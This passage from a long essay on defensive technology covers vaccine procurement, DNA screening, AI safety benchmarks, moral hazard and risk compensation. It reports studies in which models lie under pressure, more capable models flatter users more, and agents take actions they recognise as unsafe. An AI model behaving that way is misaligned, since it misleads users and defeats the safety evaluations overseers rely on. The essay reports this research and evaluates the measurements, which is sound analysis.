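Investors also have to believe that the government will keep its promise. If they see a 10% chance that a later government will cancel it and leave them with no return, the expected profit of £4 million becomes an expected loss of £16 million. A contract that binds the next government is therefore worth much more to a founder than an official statement of enthusiasm.

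### What happened when governments bought vaccines and drugs

The United States tried guaranteed demand on a large scale in 2004, when Congress created Project BioShield. It set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Officials could sign contracts years before a product was ready, with payment mainly on delivery.

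The first big contract failed. In November 2004 the government agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with the first 25 million due in two years. The vaccine proved unstable, VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2007 that officials had awarded the contract too early and VaxGen had accepted unrealistic risks.

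The contract protected taxpayers from paying for a vaccine that didn't work, but it left them without a new vaccine. VaxGen needed money during development, and the contract paid only at the end. The same month the contract was canceled, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund the later stages of development, and let the government pay companies when they reached milestones. In effect, Congress added grants to a scheme that had relied on purchases.

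BioShield later helped bring several products to the stockpile, including a safer smallpox vaccine. Bavarian Nordic won a $505 million contract for 20 million doses in 2007, and American regulators approved the vaccine in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox. But the government didn't keep enough doses ready. When mpox spread in 2022, most of the US stock had expired and about 2,400 doses were usable, although the government owned more vaccine in bulk in Denmark.

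The pneumococcal vaccine commitment aimed instead to get vaccines to poor countries sooner, because they often waited many years for vaccines that rich countries already used. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis. Each company agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose over the long term, and the donors topped up the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of its doses.

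A company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the target, so each qualified for $225 million.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment sped up the rollout, but the diseases and vaccines also differ in other ways.

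Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the donors were subsidising large companies for vaccines they had already developed. That criticism is fair if the purpose was invention, since both vaccines were on the market or close to it. But the donors also wanted the companies to build factories and supply poor countries at a low price, and the programme did well at this. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, joined in 2020 with a cheaper vaccine. The programme is much weaker evidence that a purchase commitment can get companies to develop a technology that is still far from ready.

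Operation Warp Speed combined several incentives during the Covid pandemic. From May 2020 the US government backed six vaccine candidates that used three technologies, and committed more than $12 billion to them by the end of the year. Moderna received money for development and an advance order. Pfizer declined the development money but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, with payment only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The government also paid for production to start before the trials had finished, which companies normally avoid because the doses are worthless if the trial fails.

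Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Other parts of the programme went badly. Two of the six candidates never won American authorisation. Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor, contaminated doses at its Baltimore plant, and congressional investigators later estimated that this ruined nearly 400 million doses. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached only about 3 million.

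Warp Speed is strong evidence that private companies can move fast with public money, but the conditions were unusual. The threat was obvious, demand was enormous, and the companies could draw on years of publicly funded research into coronaviruses and mRNA. A founder working on a disease that hasn't appeared yet lacks those advantages. Political support can also disappear. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, which gives investors reason to consider the risk of cancellation.

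### A prize for repairing software

In 2023 the US defence research agency DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition with $29.5 million in prizes for building systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams each won $2 million at the semi-final in August 2024, which gave them money to continue before they competed in the final a year later.

The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software, and the teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and correctly repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted and offered repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 a task. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize.

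A prize suited this problem unusually well because the organisers could check each repair quickly and didn't have to decide beforehand how a system should work. Few defensive problems are so convenient. For example, organisers can't create pandemics to test how well a vaccine company stops them.

The planted flaws also made the test easier to score than repairs to real software, where nobody knows how many flaws remain and a busy volunteer has to review each repair. DARPA tried to encourage adoption by requiring the teams to release their systems as open source and offering another $1.4 million for using them in software that matters to critical infrastructure. A sponsor that wants lasting protection could also pay for each repair that maintainers accept and still use a year later.

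### Voluntary and mandatory screening of DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA by post. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to screen orders. Its members have said they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

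Screening 80% of capacity could prevent far less than 80% of the harm, because an attacker can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that screen are also at a disadvantage against those that don't, because they have to pay for staff and delay their orders.

Even the suppliers that screened didn't always do it well. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that they had sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. A law that required every supplier to have a screening program would have changed little if the programs missed the same orders. A mandate needs regular test orders, and penalties for suppliers that fail them, to work.

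The United States tried something between a voluntary system and a full mandate. A federal framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Private buyers could still use other suppliers, but suppliers that wanted this large group of customers had a reason to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024.

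A mandate would also help start-ups, because every supplier would need a screening tool. A mandate is probably the cheapest way for a government to create a market in this field, since suppliers and their customers would pay for the tools.

### The 2024 def/acc cohort

Entrepreneurs First's programme should be a good test of what founders can do, because Clifford chose people specifically to build defensive companies. Besides pandemic detection and cyber defence, he wanted ideas for preserving "a shared sense of reality". Microsoft offered the start-ups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits, more than the $250,000 Entrepreneurs First proposed to invest in each.

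There is little public record of what followed. Clifford confirms on his website that he ran the programme in 2024. He also lists companies that Entrepreneurs First has funded, such as Accurx, PolyAI and Tractable, but doesn't identify any of them as products of the def/acc programme. The launch announcement couldn't name any companies because founders hadn't formed them yet, and Microsoft's announcement describes the theme without naming any.

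These accounts therefore don't show how many def/acc companies survived or found customers. Entrepreneurs First could resolve this by publishing each company's product, funding, paying users and current status, including those that closed or changed direction. Without that information, the cohort shows that defensive founders could get money and mentors in 2024, but little about how much protection they produced.

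### Start-ups and public programmes in late 2026

Investors have become more interested. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI was leading a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a month after backing Valthos, which makes biosecurity software. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Red Queen had raised $36 million in total by September 2026.

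Red Queen designs antibodies, proteins that stick to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. It uses AI to propose designs, makes and tests them in its laboratory, and uses the results to improve the next round. It wants antibodies that bind very tightly, so that each patient needs less of the drug and a factory can supply more people. The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses and plans its first clinical trials for 2027. It would move on to coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later.

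The $36 million came from investors, not customers. Even if the trials succeed, customers may become interested in Red Queen's products only after people start dying, as with the plague drug. Red Queen has a better chance than most of avoiding this problem with influenza, because the disease returns every year. A government stockpile order would make more difference to its programme on relatives of smallpox, which has almost no ordinary market.

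AI companies are also giving defenders access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme that gives vetted developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI doesn't offer to everyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* says OpenAI pays for the developers' access. It lists Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, which both work on DNA screening, among the users.

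*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes several other partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining the model with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, is using it to speed up their development, including for an Ebola strain that was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda and had no licensed vaccine. These organisations already do defensive work, so the programme doesn't have to find users after building the tool.

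The president's fiscal 2027 budget request would spare medical countermeasures and the national stockpile, Buntz reports, but cut the office responsible for health emergencies by $356 million and end the Hospital Preparedness Program. If Congress agreed, the country would keep buying drugs for emergencies but spend less on preparing the hospitals that would give them to patients.

In October 2026, Britain announced an independent non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

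Up to two-thirds of the £300 million headline figure is the companies' own services. These may be very useful, but they could cost the companies much less in cash than their stated value, and the laboratory can't spend them on nurses, freezers or clinical trials. The wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative receives £165 million of public money. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, says the part outside the laboratory is for developing countermeasures against pathogens.

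Reid also quotes Clifford's praise for the plan. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, one of the laboratory's suppliers, so his praise is weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

Most of this biosecurity package lowers the cost of making new tools. The Cabinet Office doesn't promise to buy the resulting products, although the laboratory will work with the medicines regulator on AI-designed medicines and preparations for emergencies. Other parts of the British budget come closer to creating customers. techUK welcomed £80 million for research procurement, which will pay British companies to solve problems the government has identified. In cybersecurity, Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund. Officials will also explore a "sandbox", which would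 let companies try new products under a regulator's supervision.

### From a tool to a defence

In October 2025, Moulange explained why a government could fund all of this and still get little protection. He believes defensive acceleration may be the most important strategy for reducing extreme risks from AI, but he complains that its supporters have mostly offered slogans. He argues that after choosing the right areas and technologies, somebody must make sure that defenders become faster or more effective, and he thinks this is the step people most often forget.

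"The tool isn't the defence", he writes. He describes a typical research paper that presents an AI tool that will "accelerate vaccine development". Its authors post the code online and consider the job done. But vaccine developers may not have needed the tool, may already have had a better one, or may never have heard of it. Even an interested laboratory might need a month to make badly documented code work.

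Much of the delay can come from the defenders' own institutions. Moulange says that government computer systems are slow to change and that defence procurement is a serious challenge, particularly in Britain. Many academics he knows went months without the better AI models because they were using free versions. OpenAI has since addressed part of that problem by offering eligible laboratories sponsored access (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, October 2026), but access alone doesn't guarantee that a tool will fit into their work.

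Moulange asks developers to check early that defenders want the product, and to give them prototypes while their criticism can still change it. He also wants randomised trials of "defensive uplift", meaning how much a tool improves defenders' performance. Researchers already run such trials to see how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology, and Moulange asks why nobody runs them for the experts who would have to respond to an attack.

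A trial of this kind would be practical, though the small number of experts makes it harder. Suppose teams take an average of 30 days to design a promising antibody, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a new tool saves six days. If researchers gave the tool to half the teams, they would need about 88 teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few countries have that many. But if each team did two similar tasks, one with the tool and one without, in random order, about 15 teams could be enough. That assumes a team's two times have a correlation of 0.7 and that practice on the first task doesn't help much with the second.

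Researchers would also have to measure the total time from a new virus to the first usable doses. If that takes 300 days, saving six days in design shortens the whole process by 2%. It may save no time at all if the doses then wait for the same busy factory. A trial that measured only antibody design could show a 20% improvement even if the doses arrived little or no sooner.

The proposal suits start-ups because the company, the customer and the government all have reasons to want the result. A government could tie payment to that result. For example, it might pay £500,000 for a trial with ten hospital laboratories and promise a £5 million contract if the laboratories confirmed outbreaks at least two days sooner without more false alarms. The founder would then know what to aim for, and officials wouldn't have to judge the product by its demonstration.

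### What would show that the mix works

One sign that founders and governments are supplying more protection would be that defenders still use a product, and pay for it from their own budgets, after the introductory grant or free credits end. Investment totals and company launches can't show that protection has increased, because both can rise while defenders work as before.

Evaluators also need to estimate what would have happened without the support. One method is to rank applicants, fund those above a cut-off, and compare companies just above it with companies just below. Suppose that after four years, 12 of the 20 companies just above the cut-off have a product in use, compared with 10 of the 20 just below. This suggests that the awards led to about two of those 12 products, though with so few companies even that difference could be due to chance.

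The programme could succeed even if most of its companies failed. If 19 of 20 companies closed and the last one halved the time it takes to supply a vaccine, the whole group might be an excellent investment. But the evaluator would have to count the costs of all 20 and compare the result with what the same money could have achieved if spent on masks or ventilation.

The most convincing evidence would come from unannounced exercises. Officials could give laboratories a harmless stand-in for a new virus and measure how long they took to detect it, design a treatment and produce the first thousand doses. They could also send disguised test orders to DNA suppliers every year and publish the share that got through. If those times and failure rates fell faster where governments had combined start-up funding with guaranteed demand than where they had only paid for research, the case for the combination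 would be strong. If they fell equally fast, the extra money spent on guarantees would be hard to justify.

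## The case that defensive work creates a false sense of progress

Critics think a defensive tool that nobody uses can do more harm than wasting money, which is how supporters usually see it. If ministers, funders or voters hear about the tool and conclude that somebody is dealing with the danger, they may drop other measures that were protecting people. The project could then leave people less safe than if it had never started.

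### How weak protection can do net harm

Defensive work does net harm through false confidence only if people overestimate the protection, somebody acts on that overestimate, and the action does more harm than the protection prevents. Otherwise, the project may still be a poor use of money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new app for reporting outbreaks prevents 2 deaths a year. When it launches, a health minister comes to believe it will prevent 30, so she closes a network of nurses who report outbreaks, which prevents 12. As a result, 10 more people die each year than before the app launched. If the minister had known the true figure, she would have kept the nurses.

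She might not react at all. If there is a 10% chance that she closes the network, the expected loss is 1.2 lives and the app is still slightly better than nothing, but at 25% the expected loss is 3 lives and the app does more harm than good. A defence that prevented 40 deaths would be worth having even if launching it were certain to make her close the network. The objection is therefore serious for weak defences that get a lot of publicity, and much less so for strong ones.

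A false sense of progress also depends on people being wrong about how well a defense works. If the app really did the nurses' work as well as they did, closing the network might be sensible. People may take extra risks behind protection that works, but they can do that without misjudging how well it works.

### Papers, prototypes and test scores

Research produces visible results long before it protects anyone, and a new prototype is easier to see than an outbreak that was prevented. Moulange's complaint about researchers who post a tool online and consider the job done is partly about this gap between producing a tool and protecting people. If half of all prototypes become products, half of those products find users, and half of those work well in practice, only one prototype in eight protects anyone, and a minister who counts every prototype as a defence overestimates the protection eightfold.

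The best-documented version of this mistake comes from AI, where researchers measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether these benchmarks measure safety or merely how capable a model is.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so it was a reasonable summary of each model's general ability.

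Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

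| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite an automated attack | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
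| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without doing any work on truthfulness, and advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They think it can happen through public relations, grant applications, or because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem. The more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they answered more questions about dangerous biology correctly.

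Calibration shows how a reasonable-looking measure can go wrong. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often use the Brier score, in which lower is better. For a model that always expresses the same confidence, it comes to

**(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)**

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is 95% sure and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet its score of 0.0925 is much lower, and so better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone.

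An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a bigger model gives fewer false medical answers, patients benefit whatever the cause. But the correlation affects how much credit safety research deserves. Suppose last year's model scored 60 on a truthfulness test, and this year's scores 82 with a new safety technique and 80 without it. The technique added only 2 points, but a press release could truthfully report a gain of 22.

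The study is about scores, so it can't show how many people draw the wrong conclusion from them, but it does give one example of misuse. A bias test called BBQ includes some questions as a check on ordinary reading comprehension. Scores on these questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

### What later studies of benchmarks found

Later research has separated safety from capability more successfully. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty by giving a model a reason to mislead, such as when writing a press statement, then asking it neutrally what it believed. If its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, it counted as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy but −59.9% with honesty. A customer who took accuracy as a sign of honesty would tend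 to choose the less honest models.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between safety and a popular rating of general quality. These newer tests are harder to pass just by making a model more capable, but a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

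*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found other faults in benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of agents at work are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. This gives it a score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

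The model that scores safest on one benchmark can do badly on another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, did best of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

Relying on a few models is also risky. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores among seven models, but this apparent conflict vanished when they looked at 18. The same caution applies to the weaker correlations that Ren and colleagues found among 26 models, though figures around 80% are unlikely to be due to chance.

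Most benchmarks also ignore how often a danger arises and how much harm it would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks researchers already knew about and 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the relevant kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 91,000 conversations and one for sexual content in 111. (The paper prints a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)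 The failure on sexual content would therefore happen about 800 times as often, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. These estimates don't measure which failure does more damage.

An AI agent that knows what is safe may still behave unsafely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, and in several of them agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Such an agent could get full marks on a test that measures only its knowledge of safety.

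### Does news of a remedy weaken support for prevention?

An inflated score does harm only if somebody acts on it. Researchers have studied a similar reaction most thoroughly with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight. It might work quickly and cheaply, but it would leave the greenhouse gases in the air. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. This is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with cover may take less care.

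*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested whether reading about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to act on climate change. The study used a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. One group read about climate change and solar geoengineering, including its risks. A second read about climate change and ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third read about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the purpose of the experiment. Participants then gave their views on a carbon tax and said whether they planned to reduce their own emissions. They could also click on climate petitions and donate some of their earnings from the experiment to climate charities.

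Reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on people's answers, and further tests gave evidence against a meaningfully large one. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo chose a sample large enough to detect an effect that explained about 1% of the variation in those answers, or a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between two equal groups. They could easily have missed a shift half that size, which would be enough to reduce support for a policy from 50% to 46% and decide a close referendum.

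Merk and Wagner used much larger samples in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, with about 340,000 observations across three experiments on Facebook. They paid for advertisements from a large American environmental group and measured how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. Some advertisements asked whether clean technology could help address climate change, while others asked the same about solar geoengineering.

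In the first experiment's broadest audience, 1.76% of users liked the page after an advertisement that presented clean technology as part of "rational" policy, compared with 1.61% for geoengineering. When the advertisements said "sensible" instead, the figures were 1.68% and 1.51%. Merk and Wagner found no significant differences.

They reasoned that if geoengineering were drawing people away from emissions cuts, its advertisements should have attracted more likes. But someone who had become complacent might scroll past, so fewer likes could also mean less concern. The differences are small on either interpretation, and a like is a very weak sign of what someone would give up to prevent climate change. Part of the funding came from a Harvard geoengineering programme that Wagner had co-directed.

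Other experiments have had mixed results. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a 2019 American study by Raimi and colleagues in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for emissions cuts. The size of the reduction depended on how the text described geoengineering. In a 2021 study by Cherry and colleagues, similar information increased support for a national carbon tax, while in 2016 Fairbrother found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. In an earlier experiment with about 650 people, Merk and colleagues found that those who learned about geoengineering made more effort to offset their emissions, perhaps because the idea frightened them.

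The experiments give little support to the idea that people abandon prevention as soon as they hear of a technical remedy, but they don't establish whether the same is true of defensive technology. Air filters and vaccines are less alarming than a plan to dim the sun, so they may be less likely to prompt extra effort at prevention. Most participants also read a fairly balanced description, whereas the objection is about people who think a remedy works better than it does. A more direct test would be to tell one group that a defence was nearly ready, give another group an accurate account of its limits, and compare how much each would spend on prevention.

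The experiments are also better evidence about citizens than about the ministers and funders who can close a programme. In a 2022 laboratory game by Andrews, Delton and Kline, people playing citizens showed no moral hazard, but people playing policymakers somewhat expected them to. If real politicians share that expectation, they may hold back a useful remedy for fear that it will make the public complacent, or assume that voters will forgive them for doing less about prevention.

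### Slowing AI as well as defending against it

False confidence is especially dangerous if AI timelines are short, because there is little time to correct it. In the short timeline Buterin found most compelling, AI with general human-level ability was three years away and superintelligence another three. Counting from January 2025, when he published *d/acc*, that means early 2028 and early 2031. This leaves too little time to build all the defences he wanted, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology. If they took a growing list of defensive projects as a reason not to slow it, the projects could do net harm.

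Buterin admitted that his first essay had no specific plan for slowing AI, and he then offered two. The milder plan is to make people legally liable for harm caused by AI. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and liability would give them a reason to want products that remain under human control. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that build AI models or offer them as a service. But liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

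If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that required weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, all the machines would stop. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could quietly exempt one company or army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

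He describes both measures as "temporary stopgaps". A task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so people would have to use the extra time to strengthen their defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation. He thinks neither the pause nor the defences would be enough without the other.

Criticism led Buterin, the best-known advocate of d/acc, to propose stronger controls than he had before, which is a good answer to the charge that defensive work makes its supporters forget about regulation. But nobody had built the switch he described. Manufacturers would have to install the chips well before the emergency, and rival governments would have to trust the three bodies. Better vaccines and air filters don't make either of these easier.

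The plan also depends on people being alarmed. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. If visible defences persuaded governments that AI was under control, governments would be slower to start the pause and probably get less done during it.

### The neglect of political institutions

The same worry applies beyond AI. A 2026 essay in The Course Correct, which the Effective Altruism Forum reposted, claims that people concerned about catastrophic risks are "overindexed" on defensive technology and "underindexed" on political institutions that can build alliances, investigate risks and deal with threats.

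The essay calls the prevailing mood a "cult of the defensive", a play on the "cult of the offensive", the belief before the First World War that new technology had made attack quick and decisive. Its author thinks enthusiasts now make the opposite error by expecting innovation to make attacks with AI or biotechnology too difficult and expensive to attempt. In the essay's invented example, a country might get more safety from an alliance with a dangerous neighbour than from an impressive border wall.

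Institutions could lose funding to defensive technology because their results are harder to see. A funder can photograph a new laboratory, but has much less to show for good intelligence-sharing or a treaty inspection that finds nothing. Many defences also depend on institutions. A sensor that detects a new virus won't help if the health ministry ignores the warning.

But the essay gives no figures for how much money or how many people go to each kind of work. Even a very lopsided split wouldn't prove the point, because some kinds of work cost more than others. If a vaccine programme needs £90 million and a team of treaty experts needs £10 million, spending nine times as much on the vaccine could be right. The best split depends on where the next £1 million would do more good.

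The charge also confuses opportunity cost with displacement. If a foundation prefers technology and would never have paid for diplomacy, its spending on vaccines hasn't weakened any institution. The false-progress objection applies only if a foundation or government neglects institutions because it thinks technology will handle the problem. The American budget request that Buntz described, which would keep buying medical countermeasures but end a programme that prepares hospitals, may be an example. However, there is no evidence that officials proposed the cut because the countermeasures reassured them.

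The best-known supporters of defensive technology don't fit the essay's description very well either. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies, Clifford helped create the AI Safety Institute, and Buterin proposed a global pause. The essay also says that careful defensive work has an important place. Its criticism applies better to funders who adopt these supporters' slogan but not their other ideas.

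### Better measurement and louder supporters

Visible defence might draw attention to a danger rather than away from it. People who see sensors at an airport may start thinking about pandemics. The scientists, companies and customers involved also have a reason to keep the subject in the news, and they can object when a government loses interest. Cherry's carbon tax result and Merk's earlier experiment fit this view, but the Facebook experiments found little increase in concern.

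Companies that sell defensive technology will also have their own interests. A company that makes air filters will campaign for air filters, and perhaps not for stricter rules on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Politicians may hear a lot about the danger and still conclude that buying filters is enough, which would add to the false sense of progress.

The other reply is that researchers should fix bad measurement rather than do less defensive work. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability. Wang and colleagues would have researchers publish each type of error separately, which would expose a program that always answers "unsafe". It also helps to compare the same model with and without a technique. The MASK paper reports that an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2% but left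 it far from reliable.

Better methods don't always last, however. Ren and colleagues describe early research that tested whether image-recognition systems could cope with distorted pictures, using scores that adjusted for general ability. Later researchers drifted back to measures on which a more capable system could score better without any special work on distortion. A company whose score makes it look good has little reason to switch to a more accurate measure, so funders and regulators may have to require one.

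Overestimation is the best supported of the three steps, at least for AI benchmarks. The geoengineering experiments are mostly evidence against a large public reaction, and they barely test how ministers and funders behave. No study has directly measured whether what people drop is worth more than the protection they gain. A government could start to find out by introducing a well-publicised defence in randomly chosen regions a few years before the others and recording what each region cuts.

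## Whether protection leads people to take more risk

People can judge a defence correctly and still take more risk because of it. A climber with a good rope tries a harder route, and a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. This risk compensation offsets some of the protection. Whether it offsets all of it depends largely on how strong the protection was.

### The break-even point

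Total harm is the amount of risky activity, or exposure, multiplied by the harm that each unit of exposure does. Suppose a protection cuts the harm per unit by a share *d*, and people respond by raising their exposure by a share *g*. Total harm is then the old total multiplied by

**(1 + g) × (1 − d)**

This is greater than 1, so that the protection leaves things worse than before, only if

**g > d/(1 − d)**

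| Share of harm prevented (*d*) | Rise in exposure that cancels it | Total harm if exposure rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 8% higher |
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% lower |
| 0.9 | 900% | 88% lower |

Greater exposure to risk cancels the benefit of weak protections more easily than that of strong ones. The share of the benefit that people lose is the actual rise in exposure divided by the rise that would cancel the benefit entirely. If exposure grows by 20%, they lose a fifth of the benefit of a protection that halves harm, but only about 2% of the benefit of one that prevents 90% of harm.

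People respond to the protection they think they have, which may differ from what they actually have. In the extreme case, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde called risk homeostasis, they raise their exposure until the danger feels the same as before. If they believe the protection prevents a share *b* of the harm, they multiply their exposure by 1/(1 − b). If it actually prevents a share *d*, total harm is multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − b), so it stays the same when *b* equals *d*. When a protection halves the harm at a given level of exposure but people believe it prevents three-quarters, they quadruple their exposure and total harm doubles.

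Few people compensate that fully, but partial compensation can still cancel the benefit. In the same example, people think they could raise their exposure by 300% and be no worse off, when the true figure is 100%, a third of that.

People who don't know about a protection have no reason to take more risk because of it. This is an advantage of steering columns that collapse in a crash and filters inside ventilation ducts.

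### Who gains and who pays

Taking more risk isn't always a mistake. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson points out that someone who drives more intensely because the car is safer gets a benefit, if only a faster trip. Counting only deaths and injuries leaves that benefit out.

When protected people take more risk, they may endanger others who don't have the protection. Suppose 20 car occupants and 10 pedestrians die each year in a town. New equipment halves the danger to occupants but does nothing for pedestrians. If drivers then speed up enough to raise everyone's danger by 60%, 16 occupants and 16 pedestrians die each year. The occupants are still safer than before and arrive sooner, but total deaths have risen from 30 to 32.

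The break-even point is 100% for drivers alone but only 50% for the whole town, because the equipment prevents 10 of 20 deaths among drivers and 10 of 30 in the town overall. Between those two figures, drivers benefit from a change that increases total deaths.

### What happened with safer cars

In the late 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, collapsible steering columns, padded dashboards and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. By that estimate, it prevented about a sixth of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, and a 20% rise in dangerous driving would have cancelled the benefit.

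In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the benefit of car safety rules had disappeared. He used figures from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. Actual deaths were about as high as he predicted. He gave two reasons for this "virtually complete" offset. Drivers would have bought some of the safety equipment without a law, and they responded to it by taking more risk. By his estimate, the rules had saved some occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

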